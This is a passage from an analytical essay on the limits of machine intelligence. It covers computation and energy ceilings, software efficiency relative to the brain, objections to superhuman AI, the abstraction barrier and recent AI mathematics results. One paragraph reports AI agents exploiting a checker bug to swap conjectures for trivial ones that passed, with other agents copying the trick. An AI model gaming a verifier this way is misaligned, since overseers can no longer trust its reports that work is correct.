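These limits are well above the brain's efficiency. Takahashi estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts, or 10¹⁵ per joule. A more common estimate of 10¹⁵ per second gives 10¹⁴ per joule. On these estimates, the brain is 10 to 100 times as efficient as the chips of early 2025. It is probably less efficient than the best possible CMOS chip, and it is 4.5 to 5.5 orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit. Takahashi concludes that physics does not forbid an ordinary consumer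 device that computes as much as a brain. He also warns that going far beyond human performance on conventional computers would take a lot of energy. But even at his figure for the limit, 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, 10 watts would power a thousand times as much computation as he estimates the brain does.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards. For example, when adding 4 and 5, it could keep the 4 along with the 9, so that subtracting 4 from 9 recovers the 5. In principle, steps like this have no minimum heat output.

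To benefit from reversible computing, engineers would need circuits that recover the energy stored in each transistor, nearly all of which today's chips turn into heat. Such circuits have to switch slowly, so matching the speed of a conventional machine would take more of them. Whether a reversible program saves energy also depends on the hardware that runs it. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because these would require substantially redesigning the chip, and Takahashi is uncertain when or how suitable devices will arrive. Davidson and colleagues mention reversible computing as a possible way to exceed their 6 orders of magnitude but don't quantify it.

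### Room for more chips

Davidson and colleagues measure how far the number of chips could grow by the energy available to run them. Multiplying operations per joule by joules per second gives operations per second, so this factor can be multiplied by the one for better chips.

They estimate that data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10 to 20% of this, so AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. That share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they again round down to 5. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would multiply it by another billion, or 9 orders of magnitude.

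These numbers are easy to check. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 trillion watts, and 3,000 times as much is roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. The sun radiates about 6 billion times more than that third, so a further 9 orders of magnitude is reasonable and a little low. The energy estimate is therefore the firmest of the three as physics, but it is much less firm as a forecast because land, materials and construction could all run short well before sunlight does.

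Energy on this scale would mostly allow more computation in parallel. If the collectors surrounded the sun at the Earth's distance from it, a signal would take more than 16 minutes to cross from one side to the other. The nine extra orders of magnitude could therefore run an enormous number of separate systems, but not a single system that thinks quickly as a whole.

### Room for better software

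No law of physics sets a limit for software, so Davidson and colleagues use the brain as a reference point. They assume a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years of learning is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person reaches adult expertise after about 10²⁴ FLOP.

They compare this with a projected model they call GPT-6, as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. They expect its training to take 10²⁹ FLOP and assume that each of its operations is as useful as one of the brain's. On these assumptions, the model would need 100,000 times as much compute as a person to learn the same things, so software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude before it matched human learning.

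The brain is probably not the most efficient learner possible either. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) allows for about 7 more orders of magnitude of efficiency above the brain, "with very wide uncertainty", which makes 12 in total.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | 6 | 18 |
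| More chips, using energy on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using all the sun's output | 9 | 32 |

The February 2025 estimate for software was 13 orders of magnitude, which made each total one order higher. Rounding down the half orders for chips and energy also lowers the total on Earth from 24 to 23.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* lists ways AI might become more efficient than the human brain, with a range for each gain. The largest gain comes from training on more data. Under a well-known rule for language models, a model should be trained on about 20 pieces of text for every adjustable number it contains. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, or connections between its cells, but Forethought counts only 10⁹ pieces of data over 30 years, at one per second. If the same rule applied to brains, a learner with a better balance of size and data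 could match a person with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. Forethought's range for this gain is a factor of 10 to 100,000.

Better-chosen and better-presented material adds a factor of 9 to 3,000. Better learning algorithms, fewer biological constraints and easier communication between copies add a factor of 81 to 300,000. Multiplying the low ends gives about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 10¹⁴, or 14 orders. Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10 orders because some of the gains may overlap, and the 7 in the estimate is the midpoint of the reduced range.

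All of these factors are guesses, and the largest depends on a doubtful way of counting data. If a second of sight and sound counts as thousands of pieces of data, the brain is much less short of data than Forethought estimates. Forethought also admits that gains this large would far exceed any on record. The largest gain in training efficiency it cites is two orders of magnitude in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2.

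### Testing the software estimate

Published estimates for real models are far below 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. This is 500 times the compute of a human lifetime's learning, so the gap to the brain is 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 5. With the same 7 orders above the brain, the software estimate is 9.7 orders instead of 12, a factor of 200 lower, and the running totals become roughly 10, 16, 21 and 30.

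However, the comparison only works if the machine and the person are equally able. If Grok 4 is less able than a human expert, training an expert-level model with the same methods would take more compute, and the gap would be larger. If it took 200 times Grok 4's compute, the gap would be back to the original 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought's later calculation uses 10²⁸ FLOP for a system that can take over AI research, which makes the software figure 11.

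The choice of model also changes only how far today's software is from the best possible software. The best possible software is 7 orders of magnitude above the brain, whether today's software is 2.7 or 5 orders of magnitude below the brain. If the gap between today's software and the brain is smaller, developers have already made more of the possible progress.

The brain's compute is just as uncertain. One way to estimate it is to multiply the number of synapses by how often each receives a signal, and then by the number of operations needed to imitate its response. With 10¹⁴ synapses, one signal per second and 10 operations per signal, this gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With 100 operations per signal, it gives 10¹⁶, the figure Takahashi uses. Nobody knows the right number of operations, because nobody knows how much of a synapse's chemistry matters for thinking. The table shows the room for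 better software under different assumptions, in orders of magnitude. Every entry includes 7 orders of magnitude above the brain.

| Training compute of the model | Brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP (projected GPT-6) | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP (Forethought's later figure) | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 10.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 |

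Using Forethought's full range of 4 to 10 instead of 7 moves every entry by up to 3 orders of magnitude either way, so the table runs from about 6 to 16. Even the lowest figure would be a millionfold gain, but it still depends on the guesses about how far software can go beyond the brain.

Counting only a lifetime's learning also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's ability to learn. Including evolution's search would make human learning look far less efficient. But Forethought puts the human genome at about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, so evolution could not have passed on very much detailed knowledge.

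Davidson and colleagues call this work "a rough research note" and are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Forethought also considers the distance to the limits of software an especially uncertain part of its model. The estimate of 12 orders of magnitude for software is therefore much less certain than the estimate of 5 for energy on Earth, although the same sum includes both.

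Forethought defines software gains beyond the level of the human brain as extra capability from a fixed amount of compute. It thinks the possible reduction in compute for a fixed capability could be much smaller, since some minimum amount of calculation is unavoidable. Twelve orders of magnitude of software improvement therefore would not imply that developers could eventually train the projected GPT-6 with 10¹⁷ FLOP, which an H100 could perform in less than two minutes. A high ceiling on capability also does not imply that anyone could train human-level AI on a single chip.

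### From compute to capability

Effective compute does not translate directly into capability, so Davidson and colleagues extrapolate from recent experience, in which a thousandfold increase brought roughly one jump like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If this continued, 12 orders of magnitude would bring four more jumps and 32 would bring more than ten. Starting from Grok 4, software alone would bring roughly three. But these jumps are comparisons between particular past models, and the next thousandfold increase could bring a larger or smaller improvement.

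Knowing the physical limits on computation is not enough to work out how much capability each extra order of magnitude of compute would add. Genewein and colleagues point out that these limits do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Takahashi notes that for many problems the compute required grows much faster than the size of the problem. If it grows with the cube of the size, twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would let a machine solve problems 10,000 times as large. If it instead doubles with every variable added, as it does with every bit of program length in AIXItl, the same increase would allow only about 40 more variables.

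## Whether human level is near the top

Physics leaves room for machines that compute far more than a brain does. This supports the view that capability won't stop near human level only if something other than a general limit explains why human intelligence stopped where it did. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Thinking is information processing in a physical system, the brain.
2. Biology limits how well the brain can do it, through the brain's energy supply, its size, the speed of its signals and the blind search by which evolution designed it.
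3. Machines do not have these limits.
4. So nothing marks human level as a maximum.

### What holds the brain back

Penrose suggested that the brain relies on uncomputable physics. That would undermine the first step, but nobody has found any such physics. Others doubt that a machine could experience anything, which matters less here because a chess program can beat its opponents whether or not it experiences the game.

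Biology severely limits the brain's power, size and speed. Takahashi estimates that the brain runs on 10 watts, which the rest of the body has to supply. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts has ten million times as much power. Even with the chips of early 2025, which were 10 to 100 times less efficient than the brain, it could do as much calculation as 100,000 to a million brains. The brain can't grow much either, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and a nerve cell rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while an H100 chip runs at nearly two billion clock cycles a second.

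Evolution also misses some good designs, because each small change has to be useful by itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that natural selection never produced steel bones or wheels for limbs, though engineers routinely use both steel and wheels. He also argues that because brains use a lot of energy, the fossil record of our ancestors' brains growing over the last few million years suggests that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable to them. If so, returns to brain size were still rising when human intelligence emerged.

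If the width of the pelvis helped to fix human intelligence where it is, it would be a coincidence for the highest possible level to lie just above ours. That coincidence is still possible, and the argument gives no estimate of how much higher machines could go. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) sees no reason to think that people are close to the limit of intelligence, or that the limit must be far above them. He argues that complex systems can have limits that nobody would predict from their parts. His example is Dunbar's number, a correlation between brain size and group size in primates which suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships.

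### Many copies at human level

If Walsh's unforeseen limit exists and each AI system stops at human level, a large group of them might still go further. According to Genewein and colleagues, digital systems have advantages that grow with compute. These include reading several books in seconds, thinking faster on faster hardware, holding far more in working memory than a person can, and moving to a better computer when one becomes available. Operators can also copy a system along with everything it has learned, and identical copies can pool their experience, for example by averaging the changes that learning makes to their weights. A human expert, by contrast, takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and can pass on what she knows only through speech, writing and demonstration.

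The number of AI systems can therefore grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it could grow about 25-fold a year. They compare this with chipmaking, where keeping up the pace of progress now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Adding those researchers took decades, but a company could run twenty times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by moving chips from other work.

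The definition of superintelligence given earlier lets tens of thousands of experts work on a problem for ten years. With 50,000 experts, that is 500,000 years of work. A million AI systems, each running at ten times human speed, would do that much work in about 18 days.

More thinking time does not guarantee results, though. A million people of median ability, which is what human level means here, could not prove a hard theorem however long they worked on it. The argument still partly holds, because AI systems at that level overall would already be far above it at many tasks. Another problem is that copies of one model may all get stuck at the same point. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether near-identical copies can benefit in this way.

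In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine badly, because speech carries so little information between them. Machines that can exchange more information might combine much better. But the game also suggests that numbers alone may not make up for a lack of individual ability. The case for combining many machines is strongest for work that divides into parts, such as searching for software faults, and weakest for problems that need one new idea.

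### Objections that prove too much

Several objections to superhuman AI would also rule out things that plainly exist. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April Fools' Day, parodies these objections by "proving" that no machine can be larger than a person. The table pairs six of the paper's arguments with the objections to superhuman intelligence that they resemble.

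| Objection to superhuman intelligence | The same reasoning about size |
|---|---|
| Nobody understands how the brain produces intelligence, so nobody can build more of it | Nobody fully understands how a cell grows into an adult, so nobody can build anything larger |
| Intelligence has many dimensions, so "human level" means nothing | Height, weight and volume differ, so "human-level largeness" means nothing |
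| People can extend their minds indefinitely with tools and each other's help | People can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders |
| People and machines together will always outdo machines alone | A person and a machine together are always larger than the machine |
| Real intelligence requires consciousness | Real largeness is the kind meant by "larger than life" |
| Gödel's theorem and quantum mechanics forbid it | Gödel's theorem and quantum mechanics forbid it |

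Cranes exist, so each argument in the right-hand column must contain a mistake, and an objection with the same structure needs a further premise to work. The parody does not show that intelligence is as easy to increase as size, which anyone can increase by bolting more metal onto a machine. None of the parody's arguments resembles the claims that returns diminish or that human data limit a model to human concepts, so those claims need separate answers.

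Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, makes a more serious version of the objection about dimensions. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) denies that intelligence is a ladder with animals below people and machines above. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones. Similarly, two hundred years of industry have produced machines that lift, run and cut better than any person, but no single machine that does everything physical better than an average person.

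Trade-offs apply when resources are fixed. A phone is a worse camera than a professional camera of the same age, but it outperforms many specialised cameras from twenty-five years ago. A machine with vastly more compute than a brain could likewise be less than ideal at every task and still beat people at all of them. It could also consist of specialists and a program that passes each task to the right one. Kelly himself describes human minds as specialised, so a superhuman system only has to outperform people, not the best possible specialist at each task.

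Newer versions of the objection are more careful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether human intelligence is truly general. Present systems do have uneven abilities. This could delay superintelligence for a long time, because the definition requires a system to outperform people at virtually every task, and a few lasting weaknesses would be enough to disqualify it. But uneven ability doesn't limit how capable AI can become in its strongest domains or show which weaknesses will last.

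Kelly also argues that intelligence must be finite because every other physical quantity is, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" We may be, but finiteness is not evidence that we are, because a limit can be far above familiar values. For example, physicists think the highest meaningful temperature, if there is one, is around 10³² kelvin.

### Environment and culture

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky quotes at length in his reply, François Chollet argues that the limit on intelligence lies outside the brain. He holds that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company never develop ordinary human abilities. He also argues that if a better brain were enough, people with exceptionally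 high IQs would have exceptional power, but most of them live fairly normal lives. In his view, civilisation does most of our problem-solving, and a brilliant machine would be one more participant in it.

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky accepts that all intelligence is adapted to something but argues that some adaptations are much broader than others. He compares ways of predicting a coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession works for any coin with a fixed bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this chance of being heads:

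(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a coin's next toss will be heads. Its estimate is one half before any tosses, five sixths after four heads in a row, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate settles at one third for every toss, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts each toss almost perfectly. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, would learn patterns that no person could spot. People are more general learners than Laplace's rule, but the comparison gives no reason to think that machines can't be more general than people.

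The variation among people is also weak evidence about the limits of intelligence. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's, and Yudkowsky argues that it couldn't have contained much new machinery. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. People therefore share nearly all their mental machinery. Someone who judged the limits of primate intelligence by the cleverest chimpanzees would have wrongly concluded that no primate could reach the moon.

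His main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Human skill at Go is as cultural as anything Chollet describes, since players developed it over centuries by recording games and teaching pupils. AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge. It learned by playing against itself, and after three days it was far better than any person. This refutes the general claim that no single system can get beyond what a civilisation has worked out, but it doesn't show that the same can happen in medicine or politics, where nobody can run millions of trials in an accurate simulation of the world in three days.

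Chollet's essay also describes scientific progress as roughly linear, despite more scientists and better tools. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy, which also uses its output to grow, has grown exponentially. He mostly agrees with Chollet about science in recent decades but blames bureaucracy, offering little evidence. The disagreement affects how fast AI might improve more than how intelligent it could become, since linear progress has no ceiling.

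### Diminishing returns

Self-improvement has a ceiling if the gains shrink fast enough. Walsh imagines an AI system that improves itself in generations, each gaining half as much as the one before. If it starts at 1 and first gains a half, it reaches 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, but never 2. A year later, in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy pointed out that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity, as they do in the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on.

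| Generation | Each gain half the last | Harmonic series |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 2.000 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.000 | 14.39 |

Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but his example supports his argument less than it seems to. The harmonic series doesn't pass 10 until generation 12,367, and it needs about 1.5 × 10⁴³ generations to pass 100. Anyone watching a system improve this slowly would say it had hit a ceiling. A better reply is that a more intelligent system may also find better improvements, so the gains need not shrink at all. Whether they shrink depends on how research works, which can't be inferred from either series.

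Walsh argues against runaway growth in AI intelligence. He predicted in 2016 that AI would exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and he criticises the idea that human level is a special point. The diminishing returns he describes could begin at any level of intelligence.

Jeffrey Arle argued in 2025 that intelligence may be asymptotic, with improvements bringing it ever closer to a limit. Chollet has moved towards a similar position. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. A limit on capability per unit of input is plausible, but a system at that limit could still become more capable with more input. Placing the ceiling near human level would also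 require showing that human learning is already close to perfect. Forethought's rough guess is that learning could become ten million times as efficient, and nobody has a measurement that puts the figure near one.

### The abstraction barrier

Present AI models learn most of what they know from people's writing, which gives a more specific reason to expect progress to slow near human level. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the abstraction barrier and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force, gene and inflation by observing the world, proposing ideas and testing them over centuries, and their writing contains the finished concepts. A model that learns from this writing can remember more of these concepts than any person and recombine them faster, but it may be unable to form new ones. If so, the rapid rise in test scores would reflect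 mastery of existing knowledge, and progress would slow once models had caught up with it.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but limited to the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

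They are probably right about the model, but the comparison with people is unfair because no person of that time could have done it either. Getting from Newton's *Principia* in 1687 to general relativity in 1915 took 228 years, thousands of scientists, better telescopes, and new mathematics. A fair test would give many copies of the model instruments and let them share and build on their results. The thought experiment therefore supports the weaker conclusion that old text alone is not enough to produce new physics. It leaves open whether a machine that could run experiments would do worse than people did.

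A related argument is that text captures little of the world. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models copy the human model of the world, not the world itself. It cites an estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. If that is right, what people say and write leaves out nearly everything they see. Some of what is missing might contain patterns nobody has noticed. Cameras and other instruments could supply it, so this is a limit on text as a source of data.

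The limit on how fast people can communicate may even have helped them. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist N. Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that takes in and puts out data at enormous rates would need such abstractions less and might never learn to form them. If Lawrence is right, one of the brain's limitations is partly responsible for its success, which weakens the argument that removing all of them can only help. However, engineers could deliberately limit a machine's communication rate if that turned out to be useful.

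Lerchner's hypothesis also has a philosophical basis, which is its weaker part. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper about consciousness, he argues that computation cannot produce experience. A voltage in a chip varies continuously, and it counts as a 0 or a 1 only because somebody has decided which voltages to treat as which. Lerchner argues that dividing the physical world into meaningful symbols in this way requires a being with experiences. The abstraction barrier extends this argument to capability, on the grounds that a system without experience couldn't discover new basic concepts.

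The LessWrong post *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* replies that there is nothing magical about biological brains. In any case, whether AI can be capable is an easier question than whether it can be conscious. Neural networks that learn from raw images develop detectors for edges and textures that no programmer defined, and these detectors are useful whether or not the network experiences anything. An edge is a much simpler concept than a force, but it is still an abstraction from raw data. The version of the barrier worth taking seriously concerns training data.

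### Learning more than people wrote down

Learning from human text does not by itself limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a textbook contains "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author could have started with the two primes and multiplied them. A model that processes text from left to right receives 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, a chemist copies a melting point from an instrument, while the model has to infer it from the name of the compound. Predicting all human writing perfectly would require many pieces of knowledge that none of the writers had.

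That argument is about what training rewards, and real models fall far short of perfect prediction. A good predictor of human writing also predicts human mistakes, so it may answer a hard question as a typical person would. Any superhuman knowledge it has must then be brought out by other means.

Self-play is a more direct way to get past the human record. In AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, a neural network suggests promising moves. A search program looks ahead from each one and finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training adjusts the network towards the better move, which improves the next search, and the process repeats. It uses no human games, and the rules of the game determine the winner.

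Reinforcement learning with checkable answers extends the idea to mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model starts from human text, but this training doesn't require that a person has already solved the problem. Genewein and colleagues say that training on synthetic tasks of this kind has begun to use as much compute as training on text, or more. A weakness that matters for the barrier is that training can only strengthen approaches the model sometimes tries. If a problem needs a concept the model never comes up with, no attempt earns a reward and the model learns nothing.

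Some researchers think machines already have concepts that people lack. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and proposes inventing words for those that only machines have. Such concepts would be direct evidence against a ceiling near human level, but this is a position paper and doesn't test whether they exist. A pattern inside a network that nobody can name might be a new concept as powerful as force is in physics, or just a statistical oddity.

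### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Mathematics has produced the best evidence on whether models can go beyond what people know. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

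The problems changed between the early and later scores. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected set of 43 problems, issued after a review addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable as written, the early score on the rest would have been only about 9%.

The result is strong evidence against the view that models would stall well below expert mathematicians. It is weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because the mathematicians who set the problems already knew the answers. A model could solve every problem by skillfully combining known methods. Genewein and colleagues suggest more generally that rapid gains on benchmarks may come from mastering knowledge that people have defined and can check.

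Open problems are a better test because there is no human answer for a model to reproduce. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, written by a model it had not made public. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a new result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one family of geometric objects. Genewein and colleagues also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones.

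How much these results prove depends on who or what has checked them. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every logical step. Such a proof is very unlikely to contain a faulty step, but somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem mathematicians care about. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. There are hundreds of manuscripts, so mathematicians could not have assessed most of them by the day after publication.

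A case study that Genewein and colleagues describe shows why the statement of a theorem needs to be checked as carefully as its proof. Researchers set a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, which the automated checker then accepted, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A system that tries hard enough to satisfy a checker can thus get a proof accepted even if the theorem is false, though this does not suggest that the published proofs are fraudulent.

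If even a modest share of the manuscripts holds up, models trained on human text can establish truths that no person had established. That would refute the strictest form of the barrier, which holds that they can only repeat or rearrange what people know. A looser form would survive, since a proof of an open conjecture may use only definitions that people supplied. Testing that form would mean looking beyond the number of solved problems, for a definition that a machine proposed first and that mathematicians adopted because it made other problems easier, as they did with groups and limits.

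### Where nobody can check the answer

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work, because mathematics provides unusually good feedback. A program can check a proof in Lean within minutes, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. No program can check whether a business strategy is sound or whether a new law will work. Some tasks outside mathematics, such as persuasion and forecasting, also provide a score, but many important ones do not.

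Human judges can fill some of the gap, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. Most readers can tell a great novel from a poor one without being able to write either. But once two answers are both too good for a judge to assess, the judge's preference depends on style, confidence or luck, and training on that preference teaches the model to impress judges. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. They worry that AI progress could stall without tests that work above human level, and that strong optimisation will exploit flaws in whatever tests exist.

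Nobody knows how well skills learned on tasks with good feedback transfer to tasks without it. A model that has learned to look for errors in its proofs may also look for errors in its legal arguments, because both involve careful reasoning. Or it may have learned habits that work only where every term has an exact definition. The mathematics results don't show which is true, and a model could be far better than the best mathematicians but still close to ordinary professionals in fields that depend on judgement.

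In the natural sciences, feedback on new concepts is available but slow. A machine might propose a thousand new physical concepts in an hour, but testing which were useful would still depend on the speed of chemical reactions, growing cells and large instruments. Genewein and colleagues conclude that if the abstraction barrier is real, it could tie the growth of intelligence to the speed of experiments. That would limit how quickly each new concept could be established, but it would not by itself keep machines at human level, since people learn from experiments at the same slow pace and have to divide the results among many separate brains.

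## Tasks on which more intelligence stops helping

Slow experiments would delay a superhuman scientist as much as a human one, because the delay comes from the task. Some tasks also limit how well anyone can do them. At noughts and crosses, a bright ten-year-old can play as well as any possible machine, since either player can always force a draw and the child soon learns how. Whether superhuman intelligence would help with a task therefore depends on how far trained people still are from the best possible result.

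### Solved and nearly solved games

Draughts has the same ceiling as noughts and crosses, though it took far more work to find. Perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced this result in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), 18 years after they began the calculations. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to check one by one. The researchers worked backwards from the end of the game and stored the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play needed for the proof reached a stored position.

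At least one person had come close to this ceiling unaided. Marion Tinsley lost only a handful of games in four decades, and in 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Even a perfect player would have drawn with him most of the time. Against weaker opponents, though, a perfect player can still improve its results. When several moves preserve the draw, a player who understands people can choose the one most likely to confuse the opponent.

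Nobody has solved chess, but the best programs probably play close to perfectly. From the normal starting position they draw nearly every game against each other, so tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced openings. If a perfect player won 1% of its games against such a program and drew the rest, it would score 50.5%, counting a draw as half a win. That is a lead of only 3.5 Elo points, while the programs are hundreds of points above the best human players.

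Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes that when a machine first beat the world chess champion, in 1997, a handicap of one pawn was enough to give people the advantage again. Programs can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, and their progress has slowed only a little. Chess therefore has a ceiling set by the task, but it is well above the level of the best human players.

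### Chaos, noise and opponents

Weather is chaotic, which means tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin the forecast. More accurate measurements should therefore let forecasts reach further ahead. If errors doubled every 1.5 days, measurements ten times as accurate would add five days to a forecast, and each further tenfold improvement would add another five.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that each increase in measurement detail extends a forecast by less than the one before, because errors grow faster in small swirls of air than in large ones. In a standard theory of turbulence, an error takes about 0.63 times as long to spread through swirls half the size. If an error takes five days to spread through the largest weather systems, tracking swirls half as large adds 3.2 days to the forecast, the next halving adds 2.0, and so on. The total never passes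 13.5 days, however fine the measurements become. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested this with two of the best conventional weather models. It found that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, to a limit of about two weeks.

A machine-learning model has since appeared to break this limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather. They adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the actual weather as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

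The result doesn't show that anyone could have made those forecasts in advance, because the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments only compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a different model, the error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked at four days. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that the model they tested did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so it made the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit is a theoretical estimate and could be wrong, but Vonich and Hakim's experiments are weak evidence against it.

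For one-off events, the mathematics of scoring separates noise from error. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. If an event has a real probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is noise that no forecaster can remove, while (q − p)² is the forecaster's own error. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the best possible expected score is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, so an error of ten percentage points worsens the score by only 0.01.

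The amount of noise depends on what the forecaster can find out. Before a coin toss, 50% is the best anyone can do, but someone with camera measurements of the coin's speed and spin in the air could do much better. Similarly, a more capable forecaster might predict some of what looks like noise in politics by reading sources that nobody else has time for.

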